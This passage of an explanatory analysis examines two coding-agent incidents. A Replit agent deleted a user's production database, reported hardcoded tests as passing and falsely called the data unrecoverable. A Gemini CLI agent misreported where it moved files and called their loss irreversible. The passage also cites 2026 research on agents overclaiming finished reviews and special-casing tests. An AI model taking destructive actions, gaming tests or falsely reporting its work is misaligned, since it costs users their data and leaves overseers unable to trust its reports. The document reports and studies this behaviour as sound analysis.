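2. Neon started a temporary server for the branch, and the preview used that instead of the live database.
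3. Replit loaded the code saved at the checkpoint, along with the agent's memory from that time, and ran the old version of the app.

If the user then chose to roll back, Replit made the branch the project's current database.

Suppose Replit saved a checkpoint at 9:00 p.m. on July 17, when the table of executives held 1,206 records, and the agent dropped the table at 9:40. A rollback would create a Neon branch of the database as of 9:00. Because the deletion came later, the branch would contain all 1,206 records. The project would lose anything added between 9:00 and 9:40. With seven days of history, Lemkin could have done this until 9:00 p.m. on July 24.

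This is why dropping the tables did not destroy "all database versions". The agent's command changed the current contents, and Neon kept the earlier ones in its own storage. Lemkin could not have opened that storage directly either. In the support thread *Replit and Neon*, a reply to conventional-tan explains that Replit created the databases under its own Neon account, so its customers could not manage them from Neon's website. The one setting that mattered was how much history to keep, which Replit had let customers choose since March 2025 to control costs. There is no sign that the agent changed it, and the successful restore shows that enough history remained.

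Replit's public documentation also contradicted the agent's other claim. The Stack found that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback as discarding everything after the checkpoint, including "any database changes". According to the guide, a rollback affected the "development environment", which might have made a careful reader wonder whether it also restored production data. The distinction made no difference for Lemkin, because his project used one database for both development and production.

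Replit's current documentation is a poor guide to how restoration worked in July 2025. Replit's *Database* says the company moved development databases off Neon on December 4, 2025. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* says a rollback restores the development database only if the user selects an extra option, and doesn't restore the production database, which customers have to restore separately. An agent that made the first claim about a production database today would be right.

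### How Lemkin got the data back

Lemkin credits the rollback with recovering the data. Fortune, however, reported that he recovered it "manually", and Masad wrote of "a one-click restore for your entire project state".

These accounts are probably compatible. Fortune uses "manually" just after explaining that the agent had said a rollback wouldn't work, so the word most likely means that Lemkin performed the rollback himself, without the agent. It could also mean that he re-entered the records, but typing in more than 2,400 of them within a day or so would have been very difficult, and he would hardly have described that as the rollback working. Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, also understood that Lemkin performed the rollback against the agent's advice. Masad was describing what the product could do and didn't specify in his post who performed the rollback.

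Another possibility, which would fit "manually" a little better, is that Lemkin used point-in-time restore. Replit also offered this on the old Neon databases, and it returned a database to any moment in the stored history rather than to a checkpoint. He could have used it to recover the records from just before the deletion without undoing any code, and he might loosely have called that a rollback too.

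One press report in the AI Incident Database has the heading "Replit's rollback failed, then worked", which suggests that a first attempt failed. The text below it says that Lemkin tried to use the rollback system but was told that it did not support databases. That could mean that he started a rollback, or only that he asked the agent for one. If he only asked, the advice was wrong but no rollback had failed.

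It is unclear why Lemkin tried the restore feature. Masad says he contacted Lemkin on the Friday morning to offer help, so someone at Replit may have told Lemkin about the feature, or Lemkin may have found the button himself. Lemkin has not published a count of the records after the recovery, although SaaStr calls the recovery successful and mentions no losses.

### What the agent had to go on

Masad said the agent made this claim because it "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". SaaStr repeats this explanation and specifies that the missing documentation covered backups and rollbacks. Replit promised to make the agent search its documentation in future.

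The explanation is plausible. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, the same month that Replit began saving code and data together, so the models had probably learned nothing about the new system in training. They may well have learned about the old one, in which Replit rolled back code using Git. The agent's claim that rollback does not cover databases could therefore have been outdated knowledge rather than pure invention.

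But the most useful facts were public, in the quick-start guide and the blog post about seven days of history. It isn't clear whether Lemkin's agent could open web pages. If it couldn't, it could have asked him to look, which would have taken him a few minutes.

The agent could also have found out which company hosted the data by running one command to read `DATABASE_URL`, the setting where Replit stored the address an app used to connect to its database. For databases of that period, the address contained `neon.tech`. Neon's *Branch reset and restore*, which was online by March 2025, describes the history that Neon keeps and lists recovering lost data among its uses. With this information, the agent would have had good reason to doubt that the records were gone, though it would still have needed to check how many days of history the project kept.

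Missing documentation explains why the agent didn't know about the rollback, but not why it gave an answer anyway. Its claim about destroyed versions is especially hard to excuse, because it didn't need a manual to avoid making it. As far as anyone has reported, the agent never looked for stored versions or ran a command to delete any. It had run a command that emptied the current tables, and it told the user that every version had been destroyed.

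Lemkin asked on X why Replit had "lied" about this. The case for a lie is weak, because the claim made the agent's offence look much worse, and a speaker trying to escape blame would have mentioned that the deletion could be undone. A rollback would also have reset the agent's own memory, which could have been a motive to lie, but only if the agent knew that the rollback worked, and there is no written reasoning to suggest that it did. The second claim is better described as confabulation, and the first probably is too, unless the model was repeating something that had once been true.

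### Where the claim would have been right

On an ordinary Postgres server with no backups, dropping a table really does lose the data for most practical purposes. Postgres allows a change of mind only until the change is final:

```
BEGIN;
DROP TABLE executives;
ROLLBACK;
```

Here `BEGIN` opens a transaction, a group of changes that the database treats as provisional. `ROLLBACK` cancels them, so the table is not deleted. If the last line were `COMMIT`, no later `ROLLBACK` could reverse the deletion, and the owner would need a backup to restore the table.

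An agent that had just committed a change to a Postgres database could correctly say that the database's `ROLLBACK` command would not undo it. But if the agent told a Replit customer that "rollback" was impossible, the customer would think it meant the rollback button in Replit. Lemkin's summary doesn't show whether the agent confused the two, but the mistake would be easy to make because models are trained on a lot of text about the database command.

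Hosting companies also differ in which backups they keep. According to a comparison by Neon, a competing host, Supabase makes no daily backups for customers on its free plan. Amazon's standard Postgres service lets customers turn off automatic backups by setting the retention period to zero days. An agent working on a database without these backups could be right to say that the data was gone.

Even on Replit, rollback was not always available. A complaint on the company's user forum was titled *Rollback Disabled and Suggestion to Create a New Chat*, and a customer later reported in the thread that "Rollback is back". The customer who posted as conventional-tan found a whole database empty and recovered it with a rollback, but recalled that the database restore had not worked about a week earlier.

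The first claim was a reasonable guess, since many databases have no undo and the agent may have had no information about this one. But the agent presented the guess as a fact about Replit. The second claim, that the agent had destroyed the old versions, was not a reasonable guess. A server without backups has no old versions, so an agent reasoning from that case should have said that none existed.

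### The cost of a false "impossible"

SaaStr wrote that the agent's statement had nearly convinced the team that the data was permanently lost, and that it "nearly prevented data recovery". Users discover most false reports from a coding agent when they try to rely on them, such as when they click on a feature that the agent said was working. A false claim that something is impossible is harder to discover because it discourages the user from trying.

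The agent's claim might also have become true. Neon typically kept up to seven days of history for Replit, so a customer who gave up and came back a week later could find the last good version gone. In *Lost of database records*, another thread on Replit's forum, a customer describes losing every record in a project's only database on a Sunday evening. An attempt to restore it produced an error, and by Friday the customer was still hoping for help from support, with the seven days about to run out. That customer knew about the history and pressed for a restore throughout. Someone who believed an agent's assurance that no history existed would have let the deadline pass without noticing.

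Continuing to work after being told the data is gone can also cause losses. If Lemkin had accepted the loss and spent three days collecting the contacts again, Neon would still have had the old records, but a full rollback would have erased those three days of new work. On other kinds of storage, new data can overwrite deleted data that was still recoverable. A customer who thought the project was beyond saving might have deleted it.

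Lemkin lost a day at most. The Stack suggested that he should have read the manual. He could have, and the agent's false test reports had given him good reason to check what it told him. But Replit marketed the product to people who don't write code, and they would naturally ask the agent when they had a question about it. The claim that the data could not be restored was also unusually easy to believe, because people tend to trust an admission that makes the speaker look bad. They assume nobody would invent one. That assumption doesn't hold for a language model, which faces no consequences for overstating the damage it did.

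Trying the rollback, by contrast, was nearly free. A preview ran on its own branch of the database, so Lemkin could have opened a checkpoint from before the deletion and looked for his executives without risking anything. The agent did not need to know that this would work in order to recommend it. It could have written:

> I ran `npm run db:push`, and the tables are now empty. I don't know whether Replit keeps earlier versions of this database. I suggest checking the project's history or asking Replit support before you change anything else.

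If its context included the command and a look at the tables, the agent had evidence for the first sentence. The second is an admission of what it was missing, and the third follows from the second. The agent didn't need internal documentation to write any of them.

A shorter answer, "I know of no way to restore the data", would also have been true. It might not have helped Lemkin much, because a customer who can't read code could easily take it to mean "there is no way". It also leaves out the advice to stop and check, which would have protected the data.

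## What Gemini CLI told its user about the file moves

Gupta's transcript includes the agent's commands as well as its messages, so readers can compare its reports with its actions. The agent's early report of success was closer to the truth than the later confession that made the incident famous.

### What the model received after each command

Gemini CLI ran commands through its shell tool. Gupta had started the program from PowerShell, but on Windows the tool passed commands to an older command interpreter, cmd.exe. Gemini CLI's *Shell Tool (run_shell_command)*, documentation from early July 2025, lists what the tool returned, including the command's normal output, error output and exit code. It also advises checking the error fields and exit code to see whether a command worked.

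A copy of the tool's source code on Hugging Face shows the layout of the text that the model received. The copy is undated and belongs to a modified version of the program, but its fields match the documentation. After a successful command to create Gupta's new folder, the model would have received roughly this:

```
Command: mkdir "..\anuraag_xyz project"
Directory: (root)
Stdout: (empty)
Stderr: (empty)
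Error: (none)
Exit Code: 0
```

If the command had failed, the exit code would normally have been 1, and the reason would usually have appeared after "Stderr". "(root)" means the project folder, where the user started the program. The tool did not give that folder's full path or work out where `..\` led, so the model could tell from this text that a command had succeeded, but not where on the drive the new folder was.

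The tool showed Gupta less than it sent to the model. In its normal mode, it showed him only the text that a command printed. If a command printed nothing, he saw a line beginning "Command exited with code" when the exit code was not 0, and nothing when it was. The code also ignores text that arrives after a command has ended, so an error message could occasionally be lost. Even then, the model would have received the exit code, and Gupta would have seen the line reporting it. A failed `mkdir` should therefore have left a visible trace in his transcript whether or not its error message was lost.

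### From the request to the report of success

Gupta had started the agent inside "claude-code-experiments", the folder on his desktop that he wanted renamed. According to the discussion on frontpage, the new name was to be "AI CLI experiments". He did not specify where to put the new folder for the old folder's contents, and he may have wanted it inside the renamed one so that "AI CLI experiments" could hold several projects. The agent decided to put it beside the old folder instead.

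Gemini CLI first replied, "It seems I can't rename the directory I'm currently in." This was true, since Windows doesn't normally allow renaming a folder that a running program is using as its current folder. The wording suggests that Gemini CLI had just tried and failed to rename it. If so, the command's output supported the message.

The agent then proposed to "try a different approach". One programmer on frontpage is wary of this phrase from Claude too, because it tends to appear when something has blocked the task and the agent should stop and explain the problem. If the agent had stopped here, Gupta could easily have closed the program, renamed the folder himself and started again.

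LatestLY reports that the agent told him it would first create the new folder and then move the files. It ran this command:

```
mkdir "..\anuraag_xyz project"
```

`mkdir` creates a folder, and `..` stands for the folder one level up, which was the desktop. The agent carried on as though the command had worked. Gupta's analysis concludes that the command "almost certainly failed" and that the hallucination began there. But a reader who checked the transcript found no error after the command, and a failure should have produced one, so the exit code was probably 0. That would have been evidence that the agent had created a folder, but would not have shown where the folder was.

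Next the agent moved the files:

```
move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"
```

The asterisk covers every file in the current folder but not the subfolders. The agent then listed the old folder, found the files gone and the subfolders still there, and went on to move the subfolders separately. But it checked only the old folder, where the files would be missing whether they had been moved or deleted.

The agent then reported that the move was done. It had decent evidence that the files had moved, because they had left the old folder and no reader has pointed to an error from the commands. Its only evidence that they had reached the destination was the path it had typed. Assuming that they were there was careless, but announcing success after an error message would be worse.

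If one of the commands did return an error, the agent's report contradicted its own evidence and was much worse. Another user on frontpage complained that Gemini models working as agents often report changes they have not made, which suggests that this would not be unusual.

### The missing check

Gupta thought the agent should have run a read-after-write check, which means reading the disk after each write to confirm that the change had happened. According to dev.ua, he gave the listing commands `ls` and `dir` as examples. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) also notes that the agent never ran such a check after `mkdir`.

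For a folder that contains a file called notes.txt, the check could look like this:

```
mkdir "..\anuraag_xyz project"
dir ..
move notes.txt "..\anuraag_xyz project"
dir "..\anuraag_xyz project"
```

The second command lists the desktop. If the new folder is missing from the list, the agent should stop and tell the user. Gupta's agent would have stopped before touching any of his files, because the folder was not on the desktop. The check works whether `mkdir` failed or created the folder somewhere else.

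The third command moves one file, and the fourth looks for it at the destination. An agent that tests a move this way before moving the rest risks only one file.

Gupta suggested in an analysis that the many error codes `mkdir` can return might have confused the model. A programmer on frontpage replied that software usually compares the exit code with 0. That check would catch a `mkdir` that failed, but not one that created the directory in the wrong place.

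The fourth command has a weakness too. If something about the quoted path made `mkdir` and `move` use the wrong folder, `dir` might use the same wrong folder and list notes.txt there. An agent could still notice the mistake, because `dir` prints the folder's full location above the list of files, but it would have to read that line and not just look for the file's name. `dir ..` avoids the problem because it does not use the new path.

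One folder listing is worth the time for a command that moves a whole project, though an agent that listed a folder after every small edit would be tiresome to use. The listing would also have added little work for Gupta. In the code on Hugging Face, the tool asks the user to approve each command but also lets the user approve all later commands that begin with the same word, so he would have had to approve `dir` at most once.

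### The search and the attempt to undo the moves

When Gupta could not find the new folder, the agent searched for it. One reader of the transcript noticed that the agent was looking inside the old folder, although its command had targeted the directory one level up. That search was bound to find nothing, so its result did not show whether the files still existed.

The agent's tools partly explain the mistake. Besides the shell tool, it had tools for listing, searching and reading files. According to openCLI's *Gemini CLI file system tools*, documentation from the same modified version of the program, these file tools work only inside a root folder, usually the one where the user started the program. The agent repeatedly told Gupta that it could "only see and interact with files and folders inside the project directory".

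That was true of the file tools but not of the shell tool. The code on Hugging Face starts each command in the project folder unless the model names another, but it does not restrict which paths a command can include. Several commands already in the agent's context pointed outside the project, and listing the desktop with `dir ..` would have needed no more access than those had.

According to another reader on frontpage, the transcript contains command output showing that the desktop had no file or folder with the new name. This contradicted the agent's report about the destination but not its report that the files had moved, and it did not show that the files were gone.

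The agent also tried to move everything back, and the AI Incident Database records that this failed. To reverse a move, the agent has to name the place where the files are now, and it still had only the path it had never confirmed. The failure was good evidence that the path was wrong. The sensible next step was to search the rest of the drive:

```
dir C:\*xyz* /s /b
```

This command lists every file and folder on the drive with "xyz" in its name, except those that Windows hides or protects. It can be slow and may return unrelated files, but if `mkdir` had created the folder anywhere on the drive, the search would probably have found it. Instead of searching Gupta's whole drive itself, the agent could have given him the command to run.

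### The final message

The agent's last message began "I have failed you completely and catastrophically." Unlike Lemkin, Gupta is not known to have asked a leading question, so the explanation seems to be the agent's own, though most of it was wrong.

Gemini CLI said that the `mkdir` command "likely failed silently". It hedged with "likely", but it could have checked the exit code, which had been in its context, unless the software had since dropped it. A silent failure was also hardly possible, because the tool reported an exit code even when a command printed nothing. According to a comment by Gupta that a reader copied to frontpage, he later found the files in the root of his C: drive. That fits a `mkdir` that worked in the wrong place better than one that failed.

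The agent also wrote that it had "misinterpreted" its move commands as successful. If the files were on the C: drive, the commands had moved them, though not to the desktop, so the agent was retracting the part of its earlier report that was right.

The agent next said that the commands had sent the files to "an unknown location". This was accurate, because it did not know where the files were and had no evidence that they had been destroyed. It was probably also right that the project folder was now empty, since it could check the folder with its file tools and the moves should have emptied it.

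The agent then blamed "the security constraints of my environment" for its inability to search outside the project. The limit applied only to its file tools, though the agent described it as a limit on everything it could do. Its commands were not confined, since they had moved the files out of the project folder and into the root of the drive. The agent's explanation might have been right if Gupta had used Gemini CLI's optional sandbox, a restricted environment for running commands, and one reader asked why he had not.

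"I cannot find your files" was a fair account of the search. Most people would take "I have lost your data" to mean that the data no longer existed, though it could also mean only that the agent could not find it. The agent ruled out the milder meaning by calling the failure "irreversible". No command output supported that claim, and it conflicts with what the agent had written a few lines earlier. If it did not know where the files were, it could not know that nobody would get them back. The Replit agent had made the same kind of mistake about Lemkin's data.

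The rest of the message was self-reproach. "Gross incompetence" and "unacceptable" are judgments, not checkable facts, but the agent introduced the first with "My review of the commands confirms", which makes it sound like the result of an investigation. The tone is a poor guide to how much damage the agent has done, because other users had seen Gemini reproach itself this way over much smaller problems. One quoted a series of apologies from a single coding session, including "I am beyond embarrassed", and wrote that the model could start apologizing with no input after the first prompt.

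Gupta believed the agent and publicly reported his files as deleted before he searched the rest of the drive. In the comment about finding them, he apologized for raising the alarm and wrote that the agent's replies, together with later analyses by Gemini and Claude, had "really sent me down a bad rabbit hole".

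## What happened to the Gemini CLI user's files

Gupta's post gave an explanation for the loss of the files, which press reports repeated. According to WinBuzzer, which gives the fullest version, the `mkdir` command failed, so the new folder did not exist. When the destination of a move does not exist, Windows renames the file to the destination's name instead. Gemini CLI therefore gave every file the same name, and each one overwrote the previous one "until only the last file processed remained".

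That account, under which nearly all of Gupta's work would have been gone before he started looking for it, is probably wrong. Gupta had warned that he hardly knew the Windows command line and invited experts to correct him. Several readers did, within hours of one another, but they disagreed about what had happened instead.

### Three files and one name

Suppose the old folder holds notes.txt, plan.txt and app.py, and the desktop has nothing called "anuraag_xyz project". According to the standard explanation, Windows treats the agent's single command with an asterisk as three commands:

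```
move notes.txt "..\anuraag_xyz project"
move plan.txt "..\anuraag_xyz project"
move app.py "..\anuraag_xyz project"
```

The first command moves notes.txt to the desktop as a file named "anuraag_xyz project", with no extension. The second moves plan.txt to the same name and location, which overwrites the notes. The third overwrites the plan with the program. The old folder now has no files, and the file on the desktop contains only the program.

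The explanation is partly right. Computer Hope's *Microsoft DOS move command* describes `move` as a command that both moves and renames, and mistyping a folder's name while moving a single file will rename the file. So the first command would do what the explanation says. But the explanation also assumes that one command with an asterisk behaves like three separate ones, which is doubtful.

### What Windows does with an asterisk

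Gupta's analysis cited Microsoft's documentation for the renaming, but three readers on frontpage could not find the behaviour there. Microsoft does not discuss missing destinations on that page, and its only example with an asterisk moves spreadsheets from one named directory to another.

According to the page, `move` prompts before it overwrites a file, unless the command is part of a batch script (a saved file of commands). One reader posted a test in which Windows displayed "Overwrite D:\3\test\1?" and waited for an answer. Three files should produce two such prompts, which the standard explanation does not account for. But this is weak evidence against it, because the page does not cover the case where another program passes a single command to cmd.exe, the older Windows command interpreter that Gemini CLI used. Windows may not display a prompt in that case.

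A reader raised a stronger objection, writing that the agent's command would stop with the message "Cannot move multiple files to a single file" instead of overwriting anything. The help text built into Windows supports this. It defines the destination as a drive, a directory or a combination of the two, and allows a new file name only when the user is moving one file. With three files and no folder, the command should fail and leave all three files where they are.

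Other command interpreters have similar protection. JP Software, which makes an alternative to cmd.exe, documents that its `move` command displays an error and exits if the destination for several files is not a directory. PowerShell's protection is slightly weaker. According to Microsoft's *Move-Item* documentation, PowerShell gives the first file the missing folder's name, then reports an error because a file with that name already exists. The first file ends up with the wrong name, but the next file does not overwrite it.

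Gupta had started Gemini CLI from a PowerShell window, but in July 2025 the agent's commands ran in cmd.exe, so PowerShell's rules did not apply. Gemini CLI switched from cmd.exe to PowerShell on October 16, 2025, according to *fix(core): prefer pwsh.exe over Windows PowerShell 5.1*, a change to the tool proposed by a developer known as kaluchi (2026).

One reader on frontpage claimed that a move with an asterisk creates the missing folder. He called this "easily verified" but did not post a test, and Microsoft's page does not mention it. If he was right, the files would have gone into a real folder, which contradicts the standard explanation.

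### Nothing on the desktop

These disagreements matter less than they seem to, because each version can be checked against Gupta's transcript. The old folder was on the desktop, so `..\anuraag_xyz project` should have referred to a folder on the desktop too.

| What happened | Files left in the old folder | Item with the new name on the desktop |
|---|---|---|
| `mkdir` worked and the files moved | None | A folder |
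| `mkdir` failed and `move` stopped with an error | All | Nothing |
| `mkdir` failed and `move` created the folder | None | A folder |
| `mkdir` failed and each file overwrote the last | None | One file |
| What the transcript shows | None | Nothing |

The last row matches none of the others. A reader who went through the listings called the absence of any leftover file "the smoking gun" against the standard explanation. Gupta's analysis placed the leftover file in the old folder. Another reader thought this was a mistake, because `..` means one level up. But the file wasn't in the old folder either, where only subfolders remained after the first move.

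The subfolders remained because the asterisk did not cover them. Their presence suggests that Windows ran the command normally, but it does not show where the files went.

The agent's next commands make the missing folder on the desktop even harder to explain. `move` can rename folders as well as files, so if nothing called "anuraag_xyz project" had existed on the desktop when the agent moved the first subfolder, that subfolder should have taken the name. Either way, the moves should have left something there.

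The first four rows are based on the assumption that the path in the agent's commands led to the desktop. If it led somewhere else, the transcript makes sense.

### How the files could have reached the C: drive

Gupta later commented that he had found the files in the root (top level) of his C: drive. The comment is second-hand, but it contradicted the story he had published, so he had no obvious reason to invent it.

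It still doesn't explain how a path that began one level above the old folder could end at the top of the drive. The likely cause is the quotation marks that the agent had to put around the path because the new folder's name contains a space. Gemini CLI runs on Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, and Node.js may add its own quotation marks when it passes a command to another program.

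GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, described the problem while repairing an unrelated app. According to its *Fix "filename, directory name, or volume label syntax is incorrect" on CMD/Terminal* (2026), Node.js puts a backslash before each quotation mark inside the command to show that the mark is part of the text. But cmd.exe does not use backslashes that way, so it misreads the path. Docs.rs' *Function spawn_shell*, a page for Rust programmers, warns of the same mismatch.

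Applied to Gupta's folder, it would work like this:

```
The agent wrote:       mkdir "..\anuraag_xyz project"
Node.js passed on:     cmd.exe /c "mkdir \"..\anuraag_xyz project\""
cmd.exe ran:           mkdir \"..\anuraag_xyz project\"
```

cmd.exe removes the outer pair of quotation marks and keeps the backslashes. To Windows, a path that begins with a backslash starts at the root of the current drive. The `..` then has no effect, because there is nothing above the root. The command creates `C:\anuraag_xyz project` and ends with an exit code of 0.

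The `move` command would go wrong in the same way. Its asterisk is outside the quotation marks, so it still refers to the files in the old folder, but the destination is now the folder on the C: drive, where the files arrive intact. A later `dir ..` contains no quotation marks, so it lists the real desktop, which has no new folder. This explains everything in the last row of the table and where Gupta says he found his files.

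It may also explain why the agent could not bring the files back, even though it was using the same path. Suppose it tried this:

```
move "..\anuraag_xyz project\*" .
```

The second added backslash would come right after the asterisk, and Windows would probably reject the result or find no matching files. The folder would exist, but the command to empty it would not work.

The extra backslash at the end of the path is also evidence against overwriting at the new location. One reader on frontpage tried moving a file to a missing folder with a backslash after its name. Windows gave a path-not-found error and moved nothing. So if `mkdir` had failed on the C: drive, the `move` command with the extra backslash should have failed too, and the files would have stayed in the old folder.

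Misread quotation marks caused a worse accident in the code editor Cursor in June 2026. A user had Cursor's agent move a folder to another drive, and the agent then tried to delete the empty original from the desktop. According to the user's report, *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*, the command instead ran on the root of the C: drive and deleted about 200 GB. Cursor's staff replied that this matched known behaviour on Windows. The two faults are related but not identical, because Cursor's agent wrote the nested quotation marks itself, whereas Node.js would have added them in Gupta's case.

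Nobody is known to have tested this explanation on the version of Gemini CLI that Gupta used. Node.js has a setting, `windowsVerbatimArguments`, that passes a command on unchanged, and it turns this setting on automatically when a program asks it to open cmd.exe as a shell. If this setting was on when Gemini CLI ran the command in July 2025, the quotation marks would have arrived intact.

A small clue suggests that it did not. The Gemini CLI documentation from that month gives the command as `cmd.exe /c`. By October, according to kaluchi, it was `cmd.exe /d /s /c`, the form Node.js produces when it opens the shell itself. Google may have changed how the program called cmd.exe between those dates, and the July version may have had the fault. Or the documentation may have left out two options that most readers don't need.

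### Could the project restriction have interfered?

Before the C: drive comment was widely known, some readers suspected that the agent's restriction to its project folder had caused the problem. One asked whether `mkdir` had failed because the desktop was outside that folder. That would explain the missing folder but not the missing files, because the same restriction should also have blocked `move` and left the files where they were.

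Another reader suggested that the software had noticed that the destination was outside the project and deleted the files instead of moving them, "because hey at least that's half way to the goal state". This fits the listings, but it would be a strange thing to program, and there is no sign that anyone did. The controls described in Gemini CLI's documentation work by command name, so a user can forbid `rm`, for example. None of them changes a move into a deletion. If Gupta's comment is accurate, his discovery of the files rules this explanation out.

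The restriction affected the agent's search, so it may help explain why the agent did not find the files, but it does not explain how they got lost.

### Did the displayed commands run?

The reader who noticed the missing leftover file also wondered whether Gemini CLI had run the commands it displayed. If none had run and the model had invented the results, the files would still have been in the old folder. Mashable reports that Gupta looked for the new folder on his desktop, so he was not relying only on the agent's claim that it was missing, and he would presumably have noticed if his files had never moved.

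A milder version, consistent with the quotation-mark explanation, is quite plausible. The agent may have written one command and cmd.exe may have received a slightly different one, with two extra backslashes. Gupta's screen would have shown the command as the agent wrote it, so the transcript would be misleading about what Windows did.

The agent's mistake is easier to understand because the model could not see the added backslashes. The tool returned the original command along with the exit code, so the text in the model's context showed a successful request to create a folder beside the old one.

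### Which messages were true

The built-in help text, the desktop listing and Gupta's own later comment are strong evidence against the standard explanation that the files were overwritten. The files very likely moved to the C: drive and survived. The quotation marks are the best available explanation for the move and fit the details closely, but this is an inference from how the software works.

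If the files did reach the C: drive, the agent was right that it had moved them but wrong about where. In that case, its confession was mostly false, although it correctly admitted that the files were in an "unknown location".

If the files had overwritten one another, the agent's report of a successful move would have been false for every file except the last, which would have survived under the wrong name. The agent would have been right to say that it had lost the data, but "unknown location" would have been misleading because it suggested that the lost files could still be found.

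Published accounts mostly give the second version. WinBuzzer wrote that the errors "irrevocably destroyed" the files, and the AI Incident Database lists that article as its only report on the incident. Mashable was more careful and reported the deletion as a GitHub user's claim.

Anyone with a spare Windows computer could settle most of this with the July 2025 release of Gemini CLI and a desktop folder of three unimportant files. They would have the agent run the same `mkdir` and `move` commands, then list the root of the C: drive. Since Gemini CLI is open source, a programmer could also check the code to see how that release passed commands to cmd.exe.

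Neither check would show whether all of Gupta's files survived. That would require comparing a list of what he found on the C: drive with the contents of the old folder before the move. Subfolders in particular may have stayed where they were. If the agent put a subfolder's name in quotation marks, cmd.exe would have looked for it in the root of the C: drive and failed to find it.

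## What the agents could have known when they spoke

The table compares the agents' main statements. In the last column, "contradicted" means the agent's context held evidence against the statement. "Unchecked" means the agent lacked the answer but could have found it, and "unknowable" means no check available to it would have settled the question.

| Statement | What was true | Evidence in the agent's context | What it could have checked | Group |
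|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit: the tests passed | Hardcoded data stood behind at least some results | Its own edit, if recent | The code file | Contradicted |
| Gemini CLI: `mkdir` "likely failed silently" | The command probably worked, in the wrong place | Probably an exit code of 0 | The exit code | Contradicted |
| Gemini CLI: it could not search outside the project | True of its file tools, false of its shell commands | Its own commands, which pointed outside | `dir ..` | Contradicted |
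| Replit: "something happened" to the data | The agent had deleted it | The push command, or nothing if the chat was new | The project's recent activity | Unchecked |
| Replit: rollback did not cover databases | It did | Perhaps outdated training, otherwise nothing | Replit's public guide | Unchecked |
| Replit: it had destroyed all database versions | Neon still had them | A command that changed only the current tables | The project's history | Unchecked |
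| Gemini CLI: the files were in the new folder | They were probably in a folder on the C: drive | The files had left the old folder | `dir ..` | Unchecked |
| Gemini CLI: the loss was irreversible | Gupta later found his files | Nothing that showed destruction | A search of the drive | Unchecked |
| Replit: it "panicked" | Unknown | The command, perhaps with a line of explanation | That line, if it existed | Unknowable |
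| Replit: it lied "on purpose" (Lemkin's paraphrase) | Unknown | The false reports, but no known record of an aim | Nothing | Unknowable |

Two of these classifications depend on how much of the conversation the model could still read. If the software had removed the edit with the fixed value from that text, the test report belongs with the unchecked statements. If the model could still read the push command on July 18, "something happened" is close to the contradicted statements.

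The statements the agents hadn't checked, including both agents' claims that the data was gone for good, were the easiest to correct. The agents could have corrected each one with one command or a few minutes of reading.

The last two rows are different because they concern motives. A model's context contains text, so a motive appears there only if the model wrote it down at the time.

### Lying or confabulating

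Lemkin said that Replit's agent had lied and hidden what it did, and many headlines repeated the charge. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) combined two incompatible explanations, since a cover-up requires an aim that a hallucination lacks. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) repeat the charge in *Spilling the Beans*, where they use the case to illustrate that models can lie under interrogation. They write that the agent deleted the database and then "lied about doing so when questioned by the user". In Lemkin's screenshots, however, the agent said yes when asked whether it had deleted the database. The vague message about something having happened came earlier.

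Ars Technica, a technology news site, described both agents as confabulating and argued that models cannot assess their own abilities.

Lemkin's view fits the rollback claim poorly, since there is no sign that the agent had information contradicting the claim. Ars Technica's explanation fits much better, because whether a product's rollback covers databases is a question about abilities.

Ars Technica's word "confabulation" is probably wrong for the hardcoded test results. A report that tests passed is about work the agent had just done, not about what it was able to do, and the evidence against the report was probably still in the agent's context.

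"Overclaim" fits this case better than "lie" or "confabulation". *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) says that an agent overclaims when its final response asserts an action or a level of completion that evidence in its own context contradicts. This definition requires no judgment about intent. The test report was an overclaim if the edit was still in the agent's context. The rollback claim was not an overclaim, because nothing in the context contradicted it.

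The test report could be an overclaim without being a lie. Lemkin's case that it was a lie rests mostly on the agent's own admissions.

Researchers do not use these words consistently either. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a catalogue of safety failures by coding agents, files 86 incidents under "deception", which it defines as an unsupported claim to have done or investigated something, so a pure confabulation would qualify. In *DecepEval*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) define deception more narrowly, as goal-directed behaviour that misrepresents the situation, and cite Lemkin's case as a real example. In their own tests, they make sure the relevant facts can reach the agent before they judge its report, which nobody has been able to do for Lemkin's sessions.

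### What agents report when they have the evidence

In several experiments from 2026, agents had to write a report while the truth about their own work was in their context. The Replit agent was probably in the same position.

Smyth and colleagues asked agents to review collections of files, such as a billing service's code or a software team's backlog. The four open-weight models ran in Claude Code, and the others ran in their makers' own command-line programs. All the files fitted in each model's context, no tool was broken, and the prompts applied no pressure. A program then used the transcript to list the files the agent had opened, counting a file if even one line unique to it had reached the agent. Another model compared this list with the agent's final report.

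In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent had not opened every file. Those 774 incomplete reviews divide as follows:

| What the final report did | Reviews | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed a complete review | 409 | 52.8% |
| Left the gap unmentioned | 213 | 27.5% |
| Admitted the gap | 152 | 19.6% |

So about four in five incomplete reviews misled the reader. Claude Opus 5 disclosed the gap in 25 of its 61 incomplete reviews, and GPT-5.6-sol did so in 3 of 59. These agents often described a partly finished job as done even though they had no failure to hide and no angry user, so false reports like the ones Lemkin received evidently do not require panic or a cover-up.

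*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) describes the experiment that most closely matches Lemkin's tests. Ozer and Nti wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with a specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. One task asked for a function that recognizes palindromes regardless of case and punctuation, but one of its tests required the function to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". Correct code fails that test, but an agent can pass it by adding a special case for that sentence. The researchers told the agent to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed.

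Five models worked through 600 episodes. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated. GPT-5.6, DeepSeek and Qwen cheated in 65% to 86% of their episodes. These three recognized the conflict in their written reasoning 95% of the time but clearly disclosed it in their reports only 27% of the time.

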